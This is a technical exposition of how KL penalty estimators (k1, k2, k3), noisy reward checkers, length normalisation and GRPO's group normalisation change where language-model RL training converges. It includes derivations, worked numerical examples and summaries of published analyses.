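Errors in the reward can do the same. Let d be the rate at which a checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The expected reward for a response is the false-positive rate plus d times the true 0-or-1 reward, so the reward gradient is multiplied by d. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rate or Fate?* that, provided d is positive, such noise changes how fast the policy learns but not what it converges to. In their model of GRPO, the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls with training time t as 1/t² if the checker is perfect and as 1/t if it rejects some correct answers, but it tends to zero in both cases. When they added artificial noise to code-generation training, accuracy rose for positive d and fell for negative d.

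That conclusion depends on leaving out the KL penalty, as their core analysis does. With a penalty and no normalisation, the noise changes β to β/d, so the optimal policy changes. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, β = 0.72 gives the correct one a probability of 0.8. If the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, d = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The effective β is then 1.2, which lowers the correct response's probability to 0.70.

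Retuning β fully corrects this kind of bias unless the scaled part has vanished. Gao, Shi and colleagues demonstrated a similar correction for a diversity bonus, which rewards a response for differing from the rest of its group. The bonus makes each response's reward depend on the others, so subtracting the group mean cancels part of it. GRPO keeps one third of the bonus's correct weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. In one of their settings, the correct solution gives the best answer a probability of 0.54, but their formula predicts 0.875 for GRPO with groups of four. Tripling the bonus's coefficient brought the trained model to the correct solution. In groups of two, the bonus cancels completely, so changing its coefficient has no effect.

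### Distortions that move the policy off the frontier

Other errors change how responses compare with one another. Suppose the weight is r′(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], where r′ is not a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant. The stationary policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r′(y)/β), which generally has lower expected true reward than the best policy with the same KL divergence from π_ref.

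Dividing rewards by response length is a simple case. In the three-answer example, suppose A is four tokens long and B and C are one token each. With no baseline and an exact KL term, dividing by length changes the rewards from (1, 0.5, 0) to (0.25, 0.5, 0). The table compares the resting policies at β = 0.2.

| Expected update | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Drift (nats) | Best reward at that drift |
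|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.323, 0.503, 0.174 | 0.574 | 1.346 | 0.574 |
| Whole gradient halved | 0.323, 0.503, 0.174 | 0.574 | 1.346 | 0.574 |
| Reward part halved | 0.077, 0.418, 0.505 | 0.286 | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Reward divided by length | 0.011, 0.735, 0.254 | 0.379 | 0.704 | 0.428 |

Halving the reward part of the gradient lowers the reward more than dividing by length does, but setting β to 0.1 would undo it. Changing β can't return the length-divided policy to the frontier, except in the limit where the penalty is so strong that the policy doesn't move. Putting the k3 estimate in the loss also changes the stationarity condition in a way that changing β can't generally undo.

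Length weighting also makes the choice of baseline matter. A baseline normally doesn't change the expected gradient because the score function has mean zero, but the score divided by length need not have mean zero. Schwab gives an example in which the expected update lowers the success rate. The policy fails with probability 0.1 after 100 steps, succeeds with probability 0.1 after one step, and succeeds with probability 0.8 after 100 steps. With the mean reward subtracted and the result divided by length, the expected update raises the logit of the short success and lowers the other two. The logit of the long success falls almost four times as much as that of failure, so failure becomes more likely.

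However, an update in the wrong direction at one policy does not determine where a run ends. In a larger simulation by Schwab, which had no KL penalty, length-normalised training first lost reward, then recovered and finished at 0.971, against 0.955 for the unnormalised update.

### What theory guarantees for biased updates

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the general method of following noisy gradient estimates. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, assume that the bias b satisfies

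‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇J‖² + ζ², with 0 ≤ m < 1

If ζ = 0, the bias shrinks along with the gradient, and training can still reach a point where the true gradient is zero. It takes more steps, by a factor of 1/(1 − m) when there is no noise. If ζ is positive, the average squared gradient is guaranteed only to fall to about ζ²/(1 − m). Smaller steps reduce the contribution of noise but don't lower this floor. At least one biased update stops exactly at the floor, so a better guarantee would need further assumptions.

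Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, compare eight sets of assumptions from earlier work and replace them with a weaker one. Apart from a limit on the size of the updates, it requires only that

∇J · F ≥ b‖∇J‖² − c

for some positive number b and some c ≥ 0. The floor on the squared gradient is then c/b. A positive definite matrix meets this condition with c = 0, which agrees with the resting-point test. But these theorems measure error against the stated objective, so they count a changed β as an error even though the policy stays on the frontier.

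A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of minimising a function that looks like |x| far from zero. Its slope is 1 to the right of x = 1, so a constant bias of −2 makes the estimated slope −1, and gradient descent increases x forever.

For the KL-penalised problem, we can bound the loss in the objective directly. Let the weight be r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + e(y), where e(y) is the error for response y. Setting the weights equal gives a resting policy π̂ proportional to π*(y) exp(e(y)/β), and it falls short of the maximum by β KL(π̂‖π*). Suppose every error is within δ of some common constant. The earlier formula for how drift grows along a path of tilts, dKL/ds = s · Var, then gives

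shortfall ≤ δ²/(2β)

Halving the errors therefore cuts the worst-case loss to a quarter, while halving β doubles it. In the length example, δ is 0.375, so the bound is 0.35, and the actual loss is 0.067.

### Updates that are not the gradient of anything

An update field F may not be the gradient of any function. If F is the gradient of a smooth function, then ∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ for every pair of parameters. For a linear field, this means that its matrix must be symmetric, as *Iterated Vector Fields and Conservatism, with Applications to Federated Learning* (2021) notes.

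Suppose the objective is J = −(x² + y²)/2, whose gradient is (−x, −y), and add a rotation of strength ω:

F = (−x − ωy, −y + ωx)

The only resting point is still the optimum, (0, 0), but this does not guarantee that training converges to it. In the small-step limit, the parameters spiral into the optimum. A step of size η, however, multiplies the squared distance from the optimum by (1 − η)² + η²ω². With η = 0.1 and no rotation, this factor is 0.81 and training converges. With η = 0.1 and ω = 10, it is 1.81 and training diverges; convergence at this ω requires a step size below about 0.02. If only the rotation remains, the parameters circle forever in the small-step limit and spiral outward with any finite step.

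Update fields that are not the gradient of any function do occur in reinforcement learning. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, study problems that discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. Many implementations omit this factor from one place in the gradient formula. Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update need not be a gradient, using a two-parameter example whose cross-derivatives differ by a multiple of 1 − γ. They also construct a problem in which the exact expected update drives the policy towards the worst possible return. That problem has a single parameter, and every continuous field in one dimension is a gradient, so the update fails there because it points in the wrong direction, not because the field rotates.

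A stop-gradient, which tells the software to treat a quantity as a fixed number, can also produce a rotation, as *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (2026) shows with another two-parameter example. Putting a KL estimate in the reward involves a stop-gradient. For whole responses this causes no rotation, because each response's weight depends only on its own probability. Write the weight as w_y(π(y)), and let W_y be a function whose derivative is w_y. Then

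E_{y∼π}[w_y(π(y)) ∇log π(y)] = Σ_y w_y(π(y)) ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ_y W_y(π(y))

The update is the exact gradient of some objective, though perhaps not the intended one, if each response's weight does not depend on the probabilities of other responses. Otherwise the update can have a rotational part, which is not the gradient of any objective. Gao, Shi and colleagues find such a part in GRPO's update when the reward multiplies a response's quality by its distance from the rest of the group.

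Updates that don't follow the gradient of any function can be unstable, as Shah and colleagues warn, but they can also converge. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to predict future reward, generally doesn't follow a gradient, yet Nota and Thomas point out that it converges under standard conditions when the predictor is linear.

### Why noise can ruin an unbiased update

An unbiased update also needs a manageable variance. For a smooth objective, the expected gain from one step is at least

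η‖∇J‖² − (L/2) η² E‖ĝ‖²

where L bounds the curvature. The second term includes the variance, so a noisy estimator needs a smaller step to make progress. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) accordingly gives a convergence guarantee that depends on the mean squared error, which combines squared bias and variance.

Differentiating k1 as a loss adds a term with mean zero, so the expected update is the same as with no KL penalty. But the term still adds noise, and when Shah and colleagues used it, several of their runs on Qwen2.5-7B and most of those on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became unstable. Importance weights over whole responses are a more extreme source of noise. They remove the bias from sampling with an older policy, but Cao and colleagues note that their variance typically grows exponentially with response length. If each token's weight has mean 1 and variance 0.01,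 independently of the others, the product over 1,000 tokens has a variance of about 21,000.

When the reward includes the KL term as k1, gradient noise can disappear at the optimum. Every response to a prompt has the same KL-penalised reward there, V, so subtracting the group mean leaves exactly zero for every sample.

### Why a tiny gradient need not mean an optimum

A small gradient can also make a run appear to have converged when it has barely started. With one logit per response, the absolute values of the reward gradient's components sum to E|r − E[r]|, which is at most the standard deviation of the reward. The gradient is therefore close to zero when nearly all sampled responses earn the same reward, whether those responses are right or wrong.

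Razin and colleagues prove a related result for neural language models trained with exact gradients and a KL penalty. Raising expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times larger. The bound holds no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward with higher variance sometimes worked better than training on the true reward.

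Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.05. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) = exp(20), so it solves the problem more than 99.99% of the time. But at the start of training, the gradient for the logit of a correct answer is only about 0.0001, and a group of eight responses contains a correct one less than 0.1% of the time. In all other groups the rewards are equal, so the sampled reward update is exactly zero. If we have a correct solution from another source, we can detect that the policy is not optimal by computing r − β log(π/π_ref) for that solution and for the sampled answers. At the optimum this quantity is the same for every response, but at the start of training it is 1 for the correct solution and 0 for the incorrect samples.

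## What happens when an estimate of the KL divergence is differentiated as a loss?

PPO and RLOO treat a sampled KL estimate as a fixed number and subtract it from the reward, while GRPO includes one in its loss and differentiates it. Even with the same estimate, these two uses generally give different average updates. To explain why, we treat each response as a single draw from the current policy, with one probability under π and one under π_ref. Splitting responses into tokens, or reusing samples from an older policy, adds further errors.

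### Three estimates of the drift

The usual estimates come from a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020). Write δ(y) = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled response y. Then

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

k1 is the plain log-ratio, which is correct on average but noisy and sometimes negative. k2 is never negative. Its average is a different divergence, which matches the KL divergence to second order when the two distributions are close.

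k3 adds δ − 1 to k1. This addition has mean zero under the policy, because Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1, so the average is still the drift. Statisticians call such an addition a control variate, and it reduces noise when it tends to be low where the original estimate is high. Any multiple c(δ − 1) would also leave the average correct. Schulman notes that the multiple with the least variance is hard to calculate, and picks c = 1 because log δ never exceeds δ − 1, which keeps k3 from going negative.

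The table applies the three estimates to the two-response example, with the policy at 0.8 and 0.2 and a true drift of 0.193 nats.

| Estimate | If A comes up | If B comes up | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

Schulman compared the estimates on two normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for both k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the true divergence was 0.5, the bias of k2 grew to 25%, and k3 had the smallest standard deviation of the three. Schulman concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better.

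Liu and colleagues object that this does not always hold, because the variance of k3 can be very large when the policy almost never gives a response that the reference model often gives. If the policy in the example gives B a probability of 0.001, the standard deviation of k3 is about 71 times that of k1.

They also object to how later work used the post. GRPO's designers cited it as support for k3 being unbiased, then differentiated k3 as a loss. But the post is about estimating the value of the KL divergence, for uses such as logging it as a diagnostic, and contains no claim about gradients.

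### The part that automatic differentiation leaves out

Let k̂ be any estimate that depends on the parameters θ. Its average also depends on θ through the probabilities of the responses, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇E_{y∼π}[k̂(y)] = E_{y∼π}[k̂(y) ∇log π(y)] + E_{y∼π}[∇k̂(y)]

The first term is the score-function part, which accounts for changes in each response's probability. The second is the path-wise part, which accounts for changes in the estimate for a fixed response. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the identity for any function of the response and the parameters in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

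Automatic differentiation computes the gradient by working backwards through the arithmetic that led from θ to the loss. Sampled responses enter that arithmetic as fixed data, so the gradient contains only the path-wise part and omits the effect of θ on how likely each response was to be sampled. If the KL estimate is in the reward instead, the code treats it as a fixed number, so the update contains only the score-function part and omits the path-wise part.

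Neither part is generally the full gradient. Shah and colleagues point out that using the same unbiased estimate in both the reward and the loss gives the full gradient, up to a normalising factor.

Differentiating an estimate k̂ as a loss omits the term E[k̂ ∇log π]. Because the score function ∇log π has mean zero, this term is the covariance between k̂ and the score function, so it is small if k̂ hardly varies from one response to another. k1 varies a great deal, and for k1 the omitted term is the entire gradient of the KL divergence.

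### Each estimate in the loss

**k1.** The reference probability does not depend on θ, so

∇k1(y) = ∇log π(y)

The average is zero, as for any score function. The reference model no longer appears in the formula, so replacing it with another model would give the same updates.

**k2.** The chain rule gives

∇k2(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] ∇log π(y)

Although k2 is the only biased estimate, differentiating it as a loss gives exactly ∇KL(π‖π_ref) on average. Automatic differentiation returns only the path-wise part of the gradient of k2's average, which happens to equal ∇KL(π‖π_ref). Adding the score-function part would make the update wrong, because it would then follow the full gradient of k2's average.

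Tang and Munos published this result in June 2025. That October, Liu and colleagues showed that k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward, and described the equivalence as "first proven in our work". Tang and Munos had already shown that k2 gives the exact KL gradient, and that a loss that applies a stop-gradient to the log-ratio gives the same estimate.

**k3.** Differentiating both terms gives

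∇k3(y) = (1 − δ(y)) ∇log π(y)

The 1 contributes nothing on average. What remains is −E_{y∼π}[δ(y) ∇log π(y)], and the factor π(y) in the expectation cancels the one in the denominator of δ:

−Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, February 2025) had already reached this conclusion. It remarks that it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended this, since *DeepSeekMath* presents the term as an estimate of KL(π‖π_ref).

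When k3 is used as a loss, its pull towards the reference model comes entirely from the control variate, δ − 1, which is optional. Tang and Munos show this by giving the control variate a weight c, so that the estimate is k1 + c(δ − 1). This estimate is unbiased for every c, but its expected gradient as a loss is c∇KL(π_ref‖π). Setting c = 0 removes the penalty, c = 2 makes it twice as strong as in k3, and c = −1 pushes the policy away from the reference model. Adjusting c to reduce noise therefore also changes the strength of the penalty.

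In the two-response example, c = 0.74 makes the estimate equal 0.193 for both responses. The covariance term that differentiating the estimate omits is then zero, so the loss gives the exact gradient when c is held fixed. With many responses, generally no single c makes the estimate constant.

### Each estimate in the reward

k1 in the reward is the KL-shaped reward, whose average update is exact. The score-function part is enough here because the path-wise part of k1 averages to zero. For each sampled response, this update is also identical to the one from k2 in the loss, before any baseline or normalisation that the algorithm applies to its rewards.

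k3 in the reward is biased. Since the two parts of the gradient add up to ∇KL(π‖π_ref) and the path-wise part is ∇KL(π_ref‖π), the score-function part must be

E_{y∼π}[k3(y) ∇log π(y)] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

The penalty therefore discourages one divergence and encourages the other. In the two-response example, B's probability has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, yet its penalty is 0.584 while A's is 0.095. Subtracting a fixed penalty from a response's reward makes that response less likely, so B's probability is pushed down further. k1 avoids this because it is negative for B, so subtracting it raises B's reward.

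The next table gives the expected gradient for each placement. The last column uses the example's single parameter θ, which raises A's probability. A positive number means the penalty moves the policy back towards the reference model.

| Estimate and placement | Expected gradient | Two-response example |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in loss | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.222 |
| k3 in loss | ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.300 |
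| k1 in reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.222 |
| k2 in reward | ∇E[k2] − ∇KL(π‖π_ref) | −0.049 |
| k3 in reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | −0.078 |

With exact averages, putting k3 in the reward amounts to maximising E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π_ref‖π). This objective has no maximum, because its last term grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that the reference model gives approaches zero, while the other terms stay bounded. Shah and colleagues measured the bias in a two-parameter model of binary sequences, small enough to compute exact gradients, and found it larger for k3 in the reward than for the other three placements of k1 and k3. Their language-model training runs with k3 in the reward collapsed.

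### How strongly k3 pulls

When k2 or k3 is used as a loss, its gradient is the score function multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is −log δ for k2, which is correct, and 1 − δ for k3. Liu and colleagues describe 1 − δ as a first-order approximation to −log δ, accurate only near δ = 1.

| Policy probability relative to reference | δ | −log δ | 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
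| 10 times higher | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 times higher | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Equal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times lower | 10 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 100 times lower | 100 | −4.61 | −99 |

When the policy makes a response much more likely than the reference model does, the k3 coefficient levels off at 1, so the penalty for raising that response's probability can't exceed β. The correct penalty keeps growing with the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

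At the other extreme, the k3 coefficient grows in proportion to δ. Liu and colleagues warn of explosive updates there. Such responses are also rare in the policy's samples, so the average pull stays moderate. With one softmax logit per response, the expected gradient of the k3 loss with respect to the logit of response a is simply

π(a) − π_ref(a)

On average, the k3 gradient is the same as the gradient in ordinary supervised training on text from the reference model. Suppose again that the policy gives B a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5. The average k3 gradient for B's logit is −0.499, while the correct one is −0.007, so k3 raises B's probability far more strongly than it should. Almost all of this effect comes from the one sample in a thousand that contains B, which has a coefficient of −499. The other 999 samples contain A and have a coefficient of about 0.5.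 A run with small batches may therefore go many steps without sampling B.

### Where reward plus k3 comes to rest

With an exact reward gradient and k3 in the loss, each response has the weight r(y) − β(1 − δ(y)). The expected update is zero at a full-support policy only if all the weights are equal. Moving the constant β to the other side gives

r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ for every response y

and therefore

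π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

λ makes the probabilities sum to one, and it must be larger than the highest reward so that they are all positive. As λ rises from the highest reward, the sum falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so exactly one λ works, and a binary search finds it. Tang and Munos give this formula. Vojnovic and Yun derive the same form from the KKT conditions for GRPO, with its normalised reward in place of r.

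The policy is the exact optimum of a different problem, in which the penalty is β KL(π_ref‖π), so a training run with k3 in the loss can converge. The table shows where it converges in the three-answer example, with β = 0.2 and λ = 1.003.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Reward r | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.323 | 0.503 | 0.174 |
| Resting policy with k3 in loss | 0.765 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
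| r + β π_ref/π at that policy | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| r − β log(π/π_ref) at that policy | 0.133 | 0.684 | 0.322 |

Under the equal-value condition, the last row should be constant, but its values differ widely. The k3 update is zero at this policy, even though moving a little probability from A to B would improve the stated objective by 0.55 per unit moved. Expected reward is 0.803, compared with 0.574 for the tilt, but the drift is 2.99 nats instead of 1.35. The penalised objective, E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), is 0.205, compared with 0.305 for the tilt.

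The ranking also changes. B is the most likely answer under the tilt but the least likely under k3, behind even C, which has zero reward. B's reward of 0.5 is now below the average, which is 0.80 under k3.

Averaging the resting condition over the policy's responses gives λ = β + E[r]. Since λ exceeds the highest reward, expected reward at the resting point is always within β of the maximum:

E[r] > r_max − β

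This holds no matter how rare the best response is under the reference model. It is not guaranteed for the exponential tilt, because the penalty for raising a rare response's probability keeps growing with the log-ratio.

A reward of 0 or 1 makes the comparison simple. Let p be the total reference probability of correct responses and x their total probability at the k3 resting point. Substituting λ = β + x gives a quadratic equation, with the solution

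x = ½ [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βp)]

Vojnovic and Yun obtain the same formula for GRPO on a two-answer question with groups of two. At β = 0.2, it gives the following probabilities of a correct response.

| Reference probability p | Exponential tilt | k3 in loss | β for which the tilt would match k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.910 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.943 | 0.824 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.600 | 0.802 | 0.17 |
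| 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.800 | 0.12 |

Compared with the intended penalty, k3 in the loss holds the policy back more on prompts that the reference model often solves and lets it go much further on prompts that the reference model rarely solves. The values in the table are resting points, and a run reaches the one in the last row only if it samples enough correct responses to learn from.

The last column also implies that no single β matches the k3 policy on all prompts. With a 0-or-1 reward, the probability of every correct response rises by one common factor and that of every wrong response falls by another, exactly as in a tilt. For any single prompt, the k3 policy therefore lies on the reward-KL frontier, but at a different β. Because that β varies between prompts, the policy is off the frontier across prompts. In the three-answer example, where rewards take three levels, it is off the frontier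 even for a single prompt.

### A bug or a different penalty?

Tang and Munos call k3 in the loss a bug. Zhang and colleagues show that the average of k3 is exactly the "unnormalised" KL divergence, a version for measures whose totals may differ from one. This version adds a correction, Σ π_ref(y) − Σ π(y), to the usual formula, and k3's control variate comes from that correction. But a language model's probabilities always sum to one, so the correction and its gradient are both zero. The identity is therefore a reason to use k3 to estimate drift, but k3's gradient in the loss is still wrong. Zhang and colleagues' own losses include an importance weight, which restores the missing part of the gradient.

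A developer could still want the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). At the k3 resting point with rewards between 0 and 1, no response falls below β/(1 + β) of its reference probability, or one sixth at β = 0.2. At the same β, the tilt can cut a response to as little as exp(−5), about 1/150, of its reference probability. Protecting what the reference model already does might be useful, since Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that KL(π_ref‖π) predicts forgetting. That is a reason to choose the forward penalty deliberately and state it, but not to call the result an optimum for KL(π‖π_ref) or to tune β as if it weighted that divergence.

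### The tabular experiments

Tang and Munos tested these derivations on a problem with 100 possible responses, using a softmax policy with one logit per response. They drew the reference logits from a normal distribution, used four samples per update unless stated otherwise, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

k2 and k3 estimated the drift itself with smaller errors than k1 when there were few samples. With many samples, as expected, k2 had larger errors than k1 because it is biased.

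Tang and Munos then removed the reward and started the policy away from the reference model, so a working penalty should bring it back. The correct estimator reduced KL(π‖π_ref) steadily. Using k3 in the loss also reduced it, but more slowly. Using k1 in the loss increased the divergence, which they attribute to noise moving the parameters at random.

The third experiment added random rewards and started the policy at the reference model. Tang and Munos tracked KL(π‖π*), the distance from the exponential tilt. The correct estimator reduced this distance to a level that depended on the number of samples per update. With k1 or k3 in the loss, the policy ended no closer to the tilt than it started.

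Increasing the number of samples separated noise from bias. With the correct estimator, the final policy kept getting closer to the tilt as the sample size grew. With k3, its distance from the tilt levelled off, but its distance from β π_ref/(λ − r) kept shrinking. This is good evidence that using k3 in the loss leads to the forward-KL solution rather than slowly to the tilt. The experiment covers only the single-draw case, with a separate parameter for every response, so it doesn't measure how large the difference is in a language model.

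### Restoring the missing part

The simplest corrections are to put k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss. It is also possible to keep k3 and repair its gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies k3 by the ratio π(y)/sg[π(y)], where sg marks a stop-gradient. The ratio equals 1, so the loss keeps its value, but its gradient is ∇log π(y). The product rule then gives

k3 ∇log π + (1 − δ) ∇log π = −log δ ∇log π

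The δ terms cancel, leaving the correct coefficient for every sample. Vojnovic and Yun had proposed the more general form, with the probability under the sampling policy in the denominator. Replacing the ratio with 1 would undo the correction, because a constant has no gradient.

The same ratio also corrects k1, but the coefficient becomes 1 − log δ. The extra 1 adds zero-mean noise, which is especially troublesome when the policy is close to the reference model, because the useful part of the coefficient, −log δ, is then small.

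*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses stop-gradients to build a loss with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. The value logged during training is then an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, and the update follows the correct gradient.

*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reported that nearly every GRPO implementation still gets this gradient wrong, and advised putting the KL term in the reward until libraries adopt the corrected k3. It also recommended that developers record which estimate they used and where they put it, because a reported β does not identify the penalty without that information.

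## What do reward normalisation and clipping do to the optimum?

GRPO also changes the reward side of the objective. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses with rewards r₁, …, r_G, and replaces each reward with an advantage:

A_i = [r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)] / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. GRPO then averages over the tokens of each response, which divides the response's contribution by its length. It also clips updates that move too far from the policy that generated the batch. Each of these steps can change where training converges. We treat each response as a single draw from the current policy, as in the analysis of k3.

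### The GRPO fixed point

Vojnovic and Yun use the expected group-relative preference P_G(y), which is the average advantage that response y receives when the policy generates the other G − 1 responses in its group. The expected reward update is E_{y∼π}[P_G(y) ∇log π(y)], so P_G(y) replaces the reward.

P_G(y) depends on the policy, because the policy supplies the competitors. Vojnovic and Yun therefore hold the sampling policy fixed, write down the KKT conditions for the best new policy, and require the two policies to be the same. With GRPO's k3 penalty, whose gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), every response with positive probability must satisfy

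[1 − (P_G(y) − P̄_G)/β] π(y) = π_ref(y)

where P̄_G is the average of P_G over the policy's responses. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so P̄_G is zero and the equation simplifies to

π(y) = π_ref(y) / [1 − P_G(y)/β]

This equation has the same form as the resting policy for k3 with an exact reward gradient, but with the expected advantage in place of the reward. It is a fixed-point equation because π appears on both sides. At a resting policy, every response must have an expected advantage below β, since its probability would otherwise be infinite or negative.

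### Groups of two keep only the ranking

In a group of two, the better response has an advantage of 1 and the worse one has an advantage of −1, whatever the gap between their rewards. P₂(y) is therefore the probability that y has a higher reward than another sampled response, minus the probability that it has a lower one.

To see what this discards, suppose B's reward in the three-answer example is 0.99 instead of 0.5, just below A's reward of 1. The reference probabilities are still 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80, and β is 0.2.

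| | A | B | C | Expected reward | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | 0.051 | 0.922 | 0.027 | 0.963 | 1.45 |
| Exact reward gradient, k3 in loss | 0.053 | 0.793 | 0.154 | 0.838 | 0.97 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 0.802 | 0.045 | 0.153 | 0.847 | 3.20 |

The last two rows differ only in how they treat the reward. Normalisation adds 2.2 nats of drift and raises the reward by 0.009, because it treats a pair containing A and B as a clear win for A. GRPO would reach exactly the same policy if B's reward were 0.01.

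When there are only two answers, there is no middle reward to distort. Let p be the reference probability of the better answer, x its probability at rest, and γ the probability that it scores higher than the other answer minus the probability that it scores lower. Vojnovic and Yun's solution is the earlier formula for k3 with β/γ in place of β:

x = ½ [1 − β/γ + √((1 − β/γ)² + 4(β/γ)p)]

If the rewards are fixed, γ is 1. If the checker is unreliable, γ equals the d defined earlier, so the noise again raises the effective multiplier to β/d.

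### Very large groups weaken the penalty

As the group grows, its mean and standard deviation approach those of the policy's own rewards, E[r] and σ. The expected advantage becomes (r(y) − E[r])/σ, and the fixed-point equation becomes

[1 − (r(y) − E[r])/(βσ)] π(y) = π_ref(y)

The division by σ has turned the multiplier β into βσ. As the policy concentrates on one answer, σ falls and the penalty weakens relative to the reward. For two answers, Vojnovic and Yun obtain

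x = [1 + 2β²p + √(1 + 4β²p(1 − p))] / [2(1 + β²)]

which is always at least 1/(1 + β²), however rare the better answer was under the reference model. The corresponding lower limit for groups of two is 1 − β/γ.

Real groups lie between these extremes, and we can compute their effect exactly when rewards are 0 or 1. If the success rate is x, the exact gradient of expected reward with respect to the log-odds of success is x(1 − x). Substituting the advantages for each possible number of successes shows that GRPO's version of this gradient is the average standard deviation of a group's rewards. The effective multiplier is therefore β times x(1 − x) divided by that average.

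| Success rate | Groups of 2 | Groups of 8 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | β | 0.54β | 0.50β |
| 0.9 | β | 0.43β | 0.30β |
| 0.99 | β | 0.38β | 0.10β |

In a group of size G, the multiplier can't fall below β/√(G − 1), which is 0.378β for groups of eight. Larger groups weaken the penalty more because their estimates of the standard deviation are more accurate.

Subtracting the group mean does much less. Since the mean includes the response's own reward,

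r_i − mean = (1 − 1/G) × (r_i − mean of the other rewards)

so mean subtraction alone gives the reward gradient the factor 1 − 1/G described earlier, as Vojnovic and Yun also derive. In groups of two with 0-or-1 rewards, mean subtraction halves the reward gradient and division by the standard deviation doubles it again, which explains the column of plain β.

### A correct answer with a probability of 0.1%

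Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer 0.1% of the time, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.2. As calculated earlier, the exponential tilt raises this to 12.9%. GRPO with groups of two raises it to 80.0%, the same probability as k3 gives with an exact reward gradient.

The k3 penalty causes all of the difference from the tilt. Vojnovic and Yun also solve GRPO with an exact KL gradient in place of k3, and for groups of two with fixed rewards the solution is the ordinary tilt. The table combines each treatment of the reward with each penalty to separate their effects.

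| Reward term | Exact KL gradient in loss | k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 12.9% | 80.0% |
| Group mean subtracted, groups of 2 | 1.2% | 60.1% |
| Full normalisation, groups of 2 | 12.9% | 80.0% |
| Full normalisation, groups of 8 | 99.8% | 91.6% |
| Full normalisation, very large groups | approaches 100% | 96.2% |

With groups of eight or more, correcting the KL gradient but still dividing by the rewards' standard deviation moves the policy further from the tilt than k3 did. With very large groups, the reward's push on the log-odds is √(x(1 − x)), while the exact KL gradient pulls back with x(1 − x) times a slowly growing logarithm. As the success rate x approaches 1, this pull shrinks faster than the reward's push, whereas the pull from k3, β(x − p), doesn't shrink.

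For larger β, the update can be zero at two different success rates when groups are very large and the KL gradient is exact. At β = 0.5 these are about 17% and 96%, compared with 0.7% for the tilt. The policy moves towards the lower rate and away from the upper one, so a run that starts at the reference model settles at about 17%, while one that starts above 96% moves towards 100%.

GRPO sometimes shifts the policy less than the tilt does. Vojnovic and Yun mention a default β of 0.04 in TRL, a widely used training library. With that β, the tilt gives this answer almost all the probability, while GRPO with groups of two gives it about 96%.

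### Is the division only a change of step size?

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division more favourably, as an adaptive step size. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, finds a compatible result in an idealised model where the policy chooses among a few solution strategies. In that model, GRPO stays within a total variation distance of 0.0003 of the path of exponential tilts over the range tested.

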